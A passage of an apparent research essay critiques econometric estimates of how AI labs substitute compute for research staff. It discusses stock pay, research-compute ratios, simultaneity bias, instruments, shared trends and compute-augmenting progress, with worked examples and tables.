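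### Pay in stock and staff outside research

Whitfill and Wu assumed that salary always makes up 40% of total pay. If labs increasingly pay in stock, salaries understate how much more expensive researchers have become. The growth in compute per employee then seems to result from a smaller change in prices, which raises the estimate of σ, toward substitution.

In the earlier hypothetical lab, the wage stays constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth and compute per employee rises 400-fold, giving an estimated σ of 2.6. Suppose the measured wage covers only salary, and salary falls from 40% to 20% of total pay. Total pay has then doubled, so the relative price of labor has risen 20-fold instead of tenfold. Since 400 is 20 squared, the true σ is 2.0 rather than 2.6.

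Stock awards at OpenAI have become large enough to make such a change plausible. Fortune (2026) puts them at an average of $1.5 million per employee, and at about 46% of the company's revenue in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly $350,000 a year. If that figure is salary alone, a researcher who also received the average stock award would get only 19% of total pay as salary. These figures are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size, because junior researchers probably receive less stock than the average and the study's data end in 2024.

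Leaving out stock pay is still too small an error to produce an estimate of 2.6 if labor and compute are complements. In the example, σ would be 1 only if the relative price had risen 400-fold, which would require total pay to have grown 40-fold relative to salary. A larger unrecorded price change could produce that estimate. Whitfill and Wu's estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 by the same arithmetic when they treated algorithmic progress as a further fall in the price of compute.

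The 40% assumption also matters where one source of wage data replaces another. For OpenAI, the wage comes from staff costs up to 2018 and from salaries afterwards. If salary was 30% of total pay in 2019 rather than the assumed 40%, the converted figure for that year is a quarter too low. A lab constant cannot absorb this error because it affects only the later years. The error would make the rise in labor's relative price look smaller and so increase the estimate of σ.

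Errors in the compute price can also change over time. A fixed discount on the market rental rate doesn't bias the estimate, but if the discount grows with the size of a lab's orders, the lab's compute price falls faster than the market rate, and using the market rate again raises the estimate. Long contracts lower the estimate if a lab keeps paying old prices after market rates have fallen. The size of either effect is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a plausible range of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for what Anthropic effectively paid in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023.

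Counting all employees as researchers lowers the total-compute estimate, biasing it toward complementarity, if product and sales staff grew faster than research staff. If the research share of the hypothetical lab's staff fell by half, compute per researcher rose 800-fold, not 400-fold, and σ is 2.9 instead of 2.6. Using an average wage for all staff may partly offset this bias. If lower-paid product staff became a larger share of employees, the average wage would understate the rise in researchers' pay, which pushes σ up.

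Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's figures, in which headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold per year from 2022 to 2024, but note that the numbers may not reflect growth in research staff. They ask labs to publish staff numbers by seniority and to count researchers and engineers separately. This would correct the headcounts but would not account for differences in ability among people with the same job.

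### Research compute as a third of training compute

Because of the one-third rule, the frontier-experiments estimate depends on headcount and not on how many experiments the labs ran. The relation is even simpler if we require the coefficients on the relative price and training compute to be σ and 1 − σ, as the model does. Putting T/3 in place of K in the frontier-experiments equation and rearranging then leaves

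ln L = constant + σ ln(rT/w)

Here rT is the cost of training compute, and rT/w is that cost measured in researchers' wages. The estimated σ is the percentage by which headcount rises when rT/w rises by 1%. In the example, the cost of training compute grew 400-fold and headcount tenfold, so σ is about 0.4, as before.

Counting product staff therefore has the opposite effect on this estimate from its effect on the total-compute estimate. If the lab's research staff grew only fivefold, σ is 0.27, and counting staff hired outside research has made it look higher. Whitfill and Wu's regression does not constrain the two coefficients, so the effect there depends on whether product hiring moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute.

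The free coefficients also make that regression sensitive to random errors in training compute. Suppose headcount really does rise with the training bill. If the training figures contain errors, the regression gives them too little weight, and the relative price picks up part of their effect because it rose over the same years. Headcount then seems to increase when labor becomes more expensive, which corresponds to a negative σ. The estimate approaches

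σ × (1 − eπ)

where π is the percentage by which training compute rose for each 1% rise in the relative price, and e is the share of errors in the variation of recorded training compute that relative prices do not account for. At DeepMind, compute per employee rose 2.3% for each 1% rise in the relative price. Headcount grew too, so π was above 2.3. Any e above 43% would then give a negative estimate for every positive σ. Because relative prices account for about 82% of the variation in DeepMind's training compute, an e of 43% requires errors to make up only about 8% of the total variation.

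Errors of this size would not be surprising, since some of the training figures repeat the previous year's. Training also often takes place before the year of release. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run probably lasted from May to September 2024, but OpenAI released the model in 2025. The negative estimates may therefore result more from errors in the training compute figures than from strong complementarity.

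The example also shows how much of the regression's close fit comes from having training compute on both sides. The logarithm of training compute varies 3.6 times as much as the logarithm of headcount. Even if headcount were unrelated to prices and training compute, training compute would account for 93% of the variation in compute per employee, compared with the study's R² of 0.98.

For the total-compute estimate, what matters is whether the true ratio of research to training compute changed. Call this ratio q. The one-third rule leaves movements in ln q out of the recorded compute-to-labor ratio, so the slope approaches

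σ − cov(ln q, ln(w/r))/var(ln(w/r))

The total-compute estimate is too low if q rose as labor became relatively more expensive, and too high if q fell. The table shows this for the hypothetical lab, where the one-third rule gives 2.6 with total compute and about 0.4 with frontier experiments.

| Change in the true ratio of research to training compute | True σ with total compute | True σ with frontier experiments |
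|---|---|---|
| Rises fourfold | 3.2 | 0.15 |
| Stays constant | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Falls to a quarter | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| Falls to a fortieth | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both estimates are too close to 1 if the ratio rises and too far from 1 if it falls. The two estimates agree if the ratio falls to a fortieth, because spending on research compute then grows as fast as the wage bill. A smaller decline would bring the estimates closer together but leave each on the same side of 1.

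### What labs spend on experiments

The report behind the one-third ratio put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. But the research figure was one year's share of a cost amortized over "multiple years". Epoch AI guesses that the period was two years, which would make the full 2024 research cost $2 billion and the ratio two thirds. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training, so Epoch AI combines the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

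Epoch AI then estimated how much of this total went to the final training runs of released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted it into dollars. Final runs cost about $500 million altogether, or roughly 10% of R&D compute spending. The remaining 90% paid for unreleased models, experiments at various scales, synthetic data and basic research.

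Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the four-lab study, later found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's R&D compute spending, taken from its Hong Kong stock exchange listing documents, with the estimated cost of training its released models. The last column below follows from the paper's percentages.

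| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.4 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.4 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.1 |

These ratios are 10 to 28 times the assumed one third. They are the right comparison because Whitfill and Wu measured training compute from released models, whereas the $3 billion OpenAI classed as training must have included much more than final runs. The gap is probably smaller in computing operations than in dollars. Denain and Wu point out that experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. The estimates also depend on a few large models. MiniMax's final-run share falls from 22.6% to about 12% if its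 video models are left out.

A commenter on the forum post had already calculated that the study's figures implied only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations of research compute for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, which would cost about $30 million. OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. The commenter also suspected that much of the $3 billion attributed to training had gone to experiments, since that sum would pay for 50 models the size of GPT-4.

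In reply, the authors showed that σ is unaffected if true research compute is always the same multiple of the recorded amount, but said the discrepancy should still make people less certain of the estimates. The algebra is right, but a multiple that trended up or down would bias σ, because the relative price of labor rose strongly over the sample.

The existing figures cover too few years to show whether the ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute rose or fell. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can copy what works and so need fewer experiments per training run. If so, the ratio would have risen at labs that caught up with the frontier during the sample, as Anthropic did. MiniMax fits this suggestion, but Z.ai devotes about as small a share of its spending to final runs as OpenAI does. The ratio may instead have fallen, if early labs ran many small projects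 without one dominant training run. A fall to a fortieth seems too large, because a lab that ended at OpenAI's 2024 ratio of 9.4 would have had to start with about 380 times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. A tenfold fall seems more plausible and would lower the true σ in the example to 1.6 with total compute and raise it to 0.77 with frontier experiments.

Spending records would let researchers drop the one-third rule. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for serving customers. It cannot separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, as it can for MiniMax and Z.ai. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a total for the first half of 2026, taken from the documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. To estimate σ from such a total, researchers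 would first have to separate spending on research from spending on final training runs and on serving customers.

Using spending data would also bring back division bias through the price of compute. If a researcher divides spending by a price to get the quantity of compute, any error in that price enters both sides of the equation, and the estimate of σ again moves toward 1. The spending form of the equation doesn't require this division, but it has the same bias because random price errors pull its slope, σ − 1, toward zero.

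A physical measure of compute would solve this problem, but Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's total computing capacity disagree. One is based on cloud spending and the other on the electrical power of the data centers OpenAI uses. The spending method gives the equivalent of 506,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, a 3.2-fold increase. The power method gives 384,000 and 1.74 million, a 4.5-fold increase. Both estimates include the chips that serve customers.

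## Hiring and compute purchases decided together

Better records alone would not settle the value of σ, because labs do not choose their inputs at random. Marschak and Andrews (1944), in *Random Simultaneous Equations and the Theory of Production*, raised this problem for firms in general. A firm that expects to be unusually productive buys more inputs, so the estimated effect of inputs in a regression of output on inputs includes some of the effect of that productivity. Economists call this simultaneity, because the firm's prospects affect its inputs and its output at the same time.

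At an AI lab, a promising method attracts investors, whose money pays for researchers and compute. If the method works, better models bring in revenue that buys more of both. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress and consider it self-evident that the loop already operates within individual companies. They add that labs finance most of their spending from outside investment, so budgets follow investors' expectations more than current revenue. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to roughly $800 billion of compute. It can pay for most of that only from future revenue or further investment, and both depend on how good its models turn out to be.

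### Why a change of scale can cancel out

Good prospects do not by themselves bias the price-based estimate, even if they lead a lab to do more research. Suppose a funding round lets a lab double its research while wages and compute prices stay the same. Under constant returns to scale, the cheapest mix of inputs depends only on relative prices, so the lab doubles both inputs, leaving its compute-to-labor ratio unchanged.

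The frontier-experiments estimate lacks this protection, because headcount is all that Whitfill and Wu's regression can explain once it holds training compute fixed. If a funding round pays for unusually many hires relative to the lab's training compute, recorded compute per employee falls, and nothing in the equation accounts for the fall. If labs also tend to raise money in years when researchers are expensive, headcount and wages rise together, and the estimate of σ comes out too low or even negative.

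### Labs that move the prices they pay

A change of scale cancels out only if prices do not respond to what labs buy, which is doubtful in AI. Few people have experience with frontier research, and Whitfill and Wu themselves note that Nvidia controls a huge share of the market for AI chips. If several labs shift their demand from people to chips, chips may become more expensive and researchers cheaper.

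To see what this does to the estimate, write k for ln(K/L) and p for ln(w/r), and leave out the constants. The labs' demand is

k = σp + d

where d is a shift toward compute at given prices, for example because a new line of research needs more experiments. The prices at which chips and researchers are available follow

p = s − bk

Here s stands for changes in supply, such as cheaper chip production, and b is the percentage by which labor's relative price falls when the compute-to-labor ratio rises by 1%. Solving the two equations gives

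k = (σs + d)/(1 + σb)

p = (s − bd)/(1 + σb)

A supply shift moves k and p in the same direction, and the sizes of the two movements reveal σ. A demand shift toward compute raises k but lowers p. If the two kinds of shift are unrelated, with variances S and D, the fitted slope approaches

(σS − bD)/(S + b²D)

If the true σ is 1.5, the price response b is 0.2, and supply and demand shifts have equal variance, the estimated slope is (1.5 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.04) = 1.25. The bias grows as demand shifts vary more relative to supply shifts.

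| Variance of demand shifts relative to supply shifts | Estimate if σ = 0.5 | Estimate if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.25 |
| 3 | −0.09 | 0.80 |
| 10 | −1.07 | −0.36 |

The estimate turns negative once bD exceeds σS. If only demand shifted, the slope would be −1/b, or −5 in this example. That slope reflects how prices respond to labs and can't be used to estimate σ.

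This bias is probably small in the total-compute estimate of 2.58, because most of the movement in relative prices over the sample came from chips doing more work per dollar, which is a supply shift. Correcting for any remaining bias would raise the estimate. The frontier-experiments estimate is more vulnerable to the bias. Holding training compute fixed removes much of the steady fall in chip prices, so the remaining supply shifts are small, while unusual hiring sprees stay in the data and may push up wages. With b at 0.2, a true σ of 0.5 would produce the published −0.10 if the remaining demand shifts varied about three times as much as the supply shifts, and a true σ of 1 would produce it if they varied between five and six times as much.

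### Productivity that raises both wages and compute

Whitfill and Wu's example of rising researcher productivity would push the estimate up, because wages and compute per employee rise together. The size of this error, and even its direction, depend on how the researchers become more productive. Suppose each one now does the work of B earlier researchers, so that BL takes the place of L in the CES function. Repeating the derivation of the price-based equation gives an additional term:

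ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln B

At given prices, higher labor productivity (B) raises compute per researcher if σ is below 1, as in Whitfill and Wu's example, and lowers it if σ is above 1, because labs then use the more productive labor in place of compute. When wages rise with B, the estimate of σ is therefore biased toward 1 in both cases. For example, if half the variation in the relative price comes from wages rising in step with B, a true σ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.75 and a true σ of 2 as 1.5.

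If labor and compute are complements, productivity growth of this kind cannot explain an estimate of 2.58, because it cannot raise the estimate above 1. A possible explanation is a change that favors compute, such as labs discovering that large experiments are more informative than they had thought. The weight γ would then rise, and labs would buy more compute per researcher whatever the value of σ. If this happened while researchers were becoming more expensive relative to compute, the estimate would be too high.

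### Costs that the recorded prices leave out

The forum commenter's guesses about Anthropic implied that an extra dollar spent on researchers yields about nine times as much research as one spent on compute. The lab may still be minimizing its costs if hiring costs far more than wages, or compute far less than the market rate. Let h be the factor by which the true price of labor relative to compute exceeds the recorded one. The price-based equation becomes

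ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + σ ln h

A ninefold gap means that h is 9. If h had always been 9, the lab's own constant would absorb it, so the gap affects the estimate of σ only if it changed over time. The table shows the direction of the bias for several causes of such a gap, assuming that each became more important as labor became relatively more expensive.

| Cause | Effect on h | Bias in the total-compute estimate |
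|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training new staff costs more than their wages | Raises it | Toward substitution |
| Labs cannot get all the chips they want at the going price | Lowers it | Toward complementarity |
| Large buyers pay less than the recorded chip price | Raises it | Toward substitution |
| A cloud partner provides compute on favorable terms | Raises it | Toward substitution |

In the hypothetical lab from earlier sections, labor became ten times as expensive relative to compute and compute per employee rose 400-fold, which gave a σ of 2.6. If h rose from 1 to 9 over the same years, labor became 90 times as expensive, and σ is 1.3. If h rose only to 3.6, the gap implied by OpenAI's spending in 2024, σ is 1.7. For frontier experiments, the correction raises σ instead. Each experiment became 400 times as expensive relative to the recorded wage, but only 44 times as expensive relative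 to the full cost of a researcher if h rose to 9, so the estimate of σ rises from about 0.4 to 0.6. Hidden hiring costs could therefore explain part, but not all, of the disagreement between the two specifications.

The commenter suspected that the main constraint on hiring was the capacity to train and manage new people, and that this had affected OpenAI and Anthropic most since 2021. The researchers agreed that such constraints might have mattered only from 2021 to 2024, and that this kind of change over time would bias the estimate of σ. They suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the regression to correct part of the bias.

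Slow hiring also delays a lab's response to prices. Suppose a lab closes half the gap between its current and preferred mix of inputs each year. A price change that lasts one year then produces only half the full response, and a regression that relies on such changes gives half the true σ. A long, steady price trend biases the estimate much less, because the lab's mix lags behind but changes at the same rate as it would without the delay. The bias toward complementarity is therefore likely to be worse in the frontier-experiments estimate, which depends on departures from the trend. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, warn generally about methods that assume firms adjust their inputs fully within each period. Conditions that allow for slow adjustment are much more complicated and require further assumptions about what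 firms expect.

Scale also no longer cancels out when labs adjust compute and staff at different speeds. If a newly funded lab doubles its compute within a year while its staff grows by only half, compute per employee rises by a third with no change in prices. Funding and the relative price of labor both rose over the sample period, so this difference in speed pushes the total-compute estimate up.

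Shortages of chips have the opposite effect, because a lab that cannot buy more chips at the going price behaves as if they cost more. American export controls impose such a limit on DeepSeek and might one day help researchers estimate σ, since no lab chose them. Even a lab with many chips must divide them among experiments, training and customers. An experiment therefore costs what the chips would have earned in their next best use, which can exceed the rental rate when customers want more than the lab can serve. Whitfill and Wu treat compute for training and customers as a separate decision, and Tadepalli leaves the division of compute among its uses in research to future work.

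Accurate prices would not remove the bias if labs get bulk discounts. If larger orders lower the price of compute, a shift toward compute raises the relative price of labor, so b in the earlier equations is negative. In the example with a true σ of 1.5, changing b from 0.2 to −0.2 raises the estimate from 1.25 to 1.63. Compute obtained through partnerships is even harder to price. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and the commenter thought that compute from such deals might not be priced at market rates. If a partner pays in computing credits that a lab cannot spend on salaries, using another chip may cost the lab very little.

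### Research output and the faster input

In the output-based equation, a change of scale does not cancel out. Leaving aside the curvature term for the moment, the equation is

ln(output) = constant + β_K ln K + β_L ln L + ω + ε

Ackerberg and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unmeasured causes. ω covers whatever the firm knows or can predict when it chooses its inputs, and ε covers surprises and errors in measuring output. On a farm, soil quality and expected rainfall belong in ω, while the difference between actual and expected rainfall belongs in ε. At an AI lab, a promising unpublished method belongs in ω. Only ω creates a simultaneity problem, because a lab cannot respond to something it does not know. Hoch (1958), in *Simultaneous Equation Bias in the Context of the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, compared two extreme models of the unmeasured causes and found simultaneity bias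 in only one of them.

Marschak and Andrews suggested that the problem is worst for inputs that a firm can adjust quickly. Levinsohn and Petrin (2000), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, set out the case of two inputs. Suppose for simplicity that ln K and ln L each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of c, and let a_K and a_L be their covariances with ω. The errors in the coefficients then approach

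error in β_K = (a_K − c × a_L)/(1 − c²)

error in β_L = (a_L − c × a_K)/(1 − c²)

A lab can usually rent more compute sooner than it can recruit and train more researchers, so a_K is larger than a_L. If c = 0.8, a_K = 0.10, a_L = 0.05 and both true coefficients are 0.5, the regression gives about 0.67 for compute and 0.42 for labor. It underestimates labor's coefficient even though the lab also hires more people when its prospects are good, because it attributes the good prospects mainly to compute, which follows them more closely. In manufacturing, labor usually adjusts faster than capital, so Levinsohn and Petrin expected the opposite error there. Labs that have to wait years for chips may resemble factories in this respect.

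Overstating compute's weight, γ, can make the estimate of σ too low or too high. The output-based method calculates σ from the coefficient on the curvature term, and that coefficient also depends on γ. Suppose returns to scale are constant, the true σ is 0.5, and the regression estimates this coefficient correctly but overstates γ. The calculated σ falls to 0.26 if γ is estimated at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, but rises to 0.57 if γ is estimated at 0.5 when it is really 0.25.

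The curvature coefficient may also be biased, in either direction. If ω is linear in the logarithms of compute and labor, the coefficients on those logarithms absorb all of the bias and the curvature is correct. But if labs with a breakthrough rush to buy chips long before they can hire, the most unbalanced labs have the best prospects, so imbalance appears to do little harm and σ looks higher than it is. If bad management leads to both a poor balance of inputs and poor research, imbalance appears to do more harm than it does, and σ looks lower than it is.

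### Why the standard remedies need many firms

Giving each lab its own constant, the simplest remedy, would not remove the effect of a discovery that changes a lab's prospects from one year to the next. Ackerberg and colleagues report that in other industries, such fixed effects have often led to implausibly low estimates of returns to scale and of capital's contribution. Using a lab's earlier inputs as instruments doesn't generally work either. Levinsohn and Petrin explain that those inputs may depend on earlier values of ω, which tend to persist. For example, a lab that succeeded last year may still have both more compute and better ideas.

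Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed a different remedy in 1996, which uses a firm's investment to infer what the firm knows. If two firms have the same capital and one invests more, that firm presumably expects to be more productive. A researcher can therefore express ω as an unknown function of capital and investment, approximate the function with a polynomial, and include it in the regression. A second step estimates capital's coefficient, assuming that firms chose this year's capital last year, before they learned of this year's surprise in productivity.

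The method assumes that ω is a single number and that investment always rises with it. It also assumes that firms face similar conditions, since otherwise a firm might invest more simply because its finance is cheaper. AI labs do not fit these assumptions. A lab with a generous cloud partner may buy more compute than a rival with better ideas. Labs may also differ in how well they use compute and, separately, in how well they use researchers.

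Ackerberg and colleagues found a further difficulty. If a firm chooses its labor based only on its capital and ω, labor has no variation left once the regression controls for both, so its coefficient cannot be estimated. Their method infers ω from investment or purchased materials at a given level of labor, and estimates all the production coefficients in the second step. This allows for hiring costs and unrecorded wage differences. It still requires ω to be a single number that can be inferred from investment or materials, and it depends on assumptions about when firms choose each input.

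The statistical theory behind the Olley–Pakes method also assumes a very large number of firms, each observed over a fixed number of years. The original method allows a different function of capital and investment in every year. Even a second-degree polynomial in those two variables has six coefficients, but no year of Whitfill and Wu's data has more than four labs.

### Local wages as an instrument

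Ackerberg and colleagues think a simpler method may be preferable where firms face different input prices for reasons unrelated to their productivity. A researcher can then use those prices as instruments for compute and labor in the output-based equation, even when firms adjust slowly. The price-based method similarly requires relative prices to move for reasons unrelated to labs' demand.

Whitfill and Wu used the local wages of skilled workers, converted at current exchange rates, as an instrument. They argued that these wages affect what a lab must pay but are unlikely to change how a global AI company does research in the short run. They put the results in an appendix and said they were still thinking about better instruments. The instrument raised both estimates slightly, to 2.77 for total compute and 0.13 for frontier experiments. The increase could mean labs' demand had been moving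 prices, but removing random errors in recorded wages would have the same effect.

An instrument must first predict the relative price, and the first-stage F statistic measures how well it does. Economists traditionally look for a value above 10. Whitfill and Wu obtained 125 for total compute and 9.9 for frontier experiments, although an F statistic from four labs is unreliable. The value of 125 is surprisingly high for a wage instrument, because most of the change in the relative price came from cheaper compute, which local wages did not cause. A likely reason is that local wages rose while compute prices fell.

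The instrument must also be unrelated to everything else that moves compute per employee. Call it z, and let u again be the error term in the price-based equation. The estimate approaches

σ + cov(z, u)/cov(z, ln(w/r))

When the instrument predicts the relative price poorly, the denominator is small, so even a slight correlation between local wages and u can cause a large error. This is another reason the frontier-experiments estimate is less reliable than the total-compute estimate.

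San Francisco wages are a doubtful instrument because AI companies help to set them. Anthropic has its principal offices in San Francisco (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and OpenAI is based there too. The two labs share much of the same local labor market, so the four labs provide only about three separate series of local wages. A hiring spree by AI labs raises skilled wages in the city and lowers the labs' compute per employee, which biases the estimate of σ toward complementarity. An investment boom could bias it the other way, because it raises the pay of all technology workers and may also let labs add chips faster than staff, which raises compute per employee.

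London is more promising, because DeepMind employs a small share of the city's skilled workers. Exchange rates also provide some outside variation, though only from one event at one lab. The pound fell sharply after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union, which made London researchers cheaper in dollars without changing how AI research works.

### What manufacturing plants offer that labs do not

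*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) uses much better variation than yearly data on a few labs can provide. It draws on Raval's comparison of American manufacturing plants in high-wage and low-wage places, which assumes that capital costs the same everywhere. The wage differences between places are persistent, with a correlation of 0.93 between 1990 and 2000, so the estimates capture how plants respond in the long run. This makes slow hiring a much smaller problem than it is in the lab data.

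The main wage measure comes from census data on individual workers and adjusts for education, experience and demographics. The plants' labor costs come from a different source, which avoids division bias. Local wages may still reflect unmeasured skill or local technology, which Oberfield and Raval expect to push σ toward 1. They therefore tested three kinds of instruments.

The first instrument uses growth in other industries. When an industry expands nationally, places that already had many jobs in it see more competition for workers, so local manufacturers have to pay more. Oberfield and Raval used only industries outside manufacturing to construct this instrument. The second follows the same logic but also uses differences in pay between industries. The third uses climate and geography, such as temperature, humidity and the slope of the land, to measure how pleasant a place is to live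 in. It guards against the possibility that growth in other industries, which the first two rely on, affects manufacturers directly as customers or suppliers.

The table gives the estimates of σ for wages calculated from employers' payroll records.

| Year | No instrument | Growth of other industries | Industry pay differences | Climate and geography | All instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
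| 1992 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1997 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2002 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2007 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Estimates using instruments based on different causes of high wages all indicate that the inputs are complements. This agreement is more persuasive than any single estimate, because a flaw in the climate instrument is unlikely to bias the industry-growth estimate by the same amount. Whitfill and Wu have only one instrument, so they cannot make this comparison.

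In the manufacturing estimates, adding a fixed effect for each company, so that the regression compares plants with the same owner, raises σ by about 0.2 on average, to between 0.55 and 0.66. Oberfield and Raval suspect that uniform pay policies reduce wage differences between a company's plants, which would bias the estimate toward 1. Local wages would likewise be a poor guide to labor costs at an AI lab that pays similar salaries in all its offices.

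Even a correct estimate of σ for individual labs could differ from σ for the industry. When wages rise, manufacturing plants that rely heavily on machinery gain a cost advantage and take business from plants that rely on labor. Oberfield and Raval estimate that this reallocation accounts for about a third of all substitution and raises σ from 0.3–0.5 for a single plant to 0.5–0.7 for American manufacturing. If compute-heavy AI labs similarly took business from other labs when researchers became more expensive, σ would be higher for the industry than for a typical lab.

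## Trends that all labs share

The four AI labs went through much the same changes at the same time, whereas manufacturing plants in different places face different wages in the same year. Chips delivered more computation per dollar, every lab could rent the new ones, and every lab trained larger models. Whitfill and Wu name as a limitation that the growth of training compute over time explains much of the variation in their data. The total-compute estimate of 2.58 therefore rests largely on one comparison, between early years with expensive compute and later years with cheap compute. Anything else that changed between those years may have affected the estimate.

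### What lab and year constants remove

Whitfill and Wu used only lab constants, which do not remove trends that all labs share. If compute per employee quadruples every year at every lab, subtracting each lab's own average removes none of that increase.

Including a constant for each year would remove the increase that all labs share. The estimate of σ would then depend on differences between labs within a year, specifically whether a lab where the relative price of labor rose more than at its rivals also increased its compute per employee more than they did.

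With so few labs, year constants would leave little variation for estimating substitution. The sample covers 11 years, so lab and year constants together would require 14 coefficients for 27 observations. DeepMind is the only lab in the sample in 2014, so that year's constant would fit its observation perfectly. The DeepMind-only regression could not include year constants.

The remaining differences in the relative price would also be unreliable. For compute prices, Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each lab used, for example Nvidia's A100 at OpenAI in 2022 and the newer H100 in 2024. If two labs used the same chip in a given year, their compute prices differ only because their cloud providers charged different rates. If one lab upgraded earlier, the difference in their prices depends on a guess about when it upgraded.

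Differences in wages would therefore matter most, and the wage data are partly guesswork too. Company accounts give staff costs for two labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, only from 2016 to 2018. In every later year, a comparison between labs uses at least one wage that Whitfill and Wu estimated from other sources. The three years with reported costs for both labs provide one wage difference each, and the lab constants remove the average of the three, which leaves two independent comparisons.

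Random errors would make up a large share of such differences, so the estimated slope would move toward zero. Where wages are calculated from accounts, errors in headcount would also move the slope toward 1. A low estimate from this regression would therefore be weak evidence about whether compute and labor are complements.

### Slopes between trending series

Two series that both grow over time will show a strong relationship in a regression even if neither affects the other. Economists call this a spurious regression. In the hypothetical lab from earlier sections, labor becomes ten times as expensive relative to compute and compute per employee rises 400-fold, which implies a σ of 2.6. Any other series that grew steadily to ten times its initial level over the same years, as the number of machine-learning papers might, would give the same slope in place of the relative price, but that slope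 would not be an elasticity of substitution.

When both series grow steadily, the slope is the ratio of their growth rates. Suppose the logarithm of the relative price rises by g each year, and unmeasured causes raise the logarithm of the compute-to-labor ratio by m each year at given prices. The price-based regression then gives

σ + m/g

The usual standard error doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if each year were independent evidence. But a lab with unusually high compute for its prices in one year tends to have unusually high compute for its prices in the next. Eleven years of steady growth contain little more information than the first and last years alone.

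The same problem arises without a steady trend if each year's value is the previous year's value plus a random change. Over a decade, two unrelated series of this kind will often appear to move together. With long series, economists can test whether the deviations from a fitted relationship die out, as they should if the relationship is real. *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation* (León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman, 2012) applied tests of this kind to American data for 1952 to 2009 and found that the deviations did die out. The longest lab series covers 11 years, too few for the test to be of much use.

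A researcher can remove a steady trend by adding the calendar year to the regression as a variable, but errors in the data then distort the estimate far more. Suppose the relative price rises by 50% a year for 11 years, the true price typically departs from this trend by 15%, and the recorded price contains random errors of the same size. The errors make up only about 1% of the total variation in the recorded price. After the trend is removed, they make up half of the remaining variation, and the estimated σ is half its true value.

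Shared trends also weaken Whitfill and Wu's argument for the frontier-experiments specification, which relies on the slope falling when they added training compute. If the original slope came mainly from a shared trend, adding any variable with similar growth would have lowered it. An easy check would be to replace training compute with the calendar year. If the slope fell as far, the fall with training compute would not be evidence that researchers need larger experiments as frontier models grow.

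### Algorithms that make compute more productive

One of the shared trends has a known direction. Algorithms improved, so the same chips could do more research work. The effect of this compute-augmenting progress follows from the earlier equation for more productive researchers, which contains the term (1 − σ) ln B for the efficiency of labor, B. Write A for the efficiency of compute, so that AK takes the place of K in the CES function. The same derivation then gives

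ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A/B)

The coefficient σ − 1 combines two effects. If compute becomes 1% more efficient, research work done by compute becomes about 1% cheaper, and the lab wants σ% more of it per researcher. Each unit of that work also needs 1% less physical compute. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel and compute per researcher stays the same. If compute and labor are complements, the second effect is larger and the lab buys less compute per researcher.

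A regression that leaves out the efficiency term attributes part of its effect to prices. Let δ be the percentage by which A/B rises when the relative price of labor rises by 1%, as measured by a regression of ln(A/B) on ln(w/r). The estimate then approaches σ + (σ − 1)δ, or equivalently

estimate − 1 = (σ − 1)(1 + δ)

| δ | Estimate if σ = 0.5 | Estimate if σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
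| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

Compute-augmenting progress makes δ positive, because algorithms improved over the same years in which labor became more expensive relative to compute. A positive δ pushes the estimate away from 1, which exaggerates how strongly labor and compute complement or substitute for each other, and it can make the estimate negative. Labor-augmenting progress, such as better tools or more talented staff, makes δ negative and pulls the estimate toward 1. If δ is below −1, the estimate falls on the wrong side of 1.

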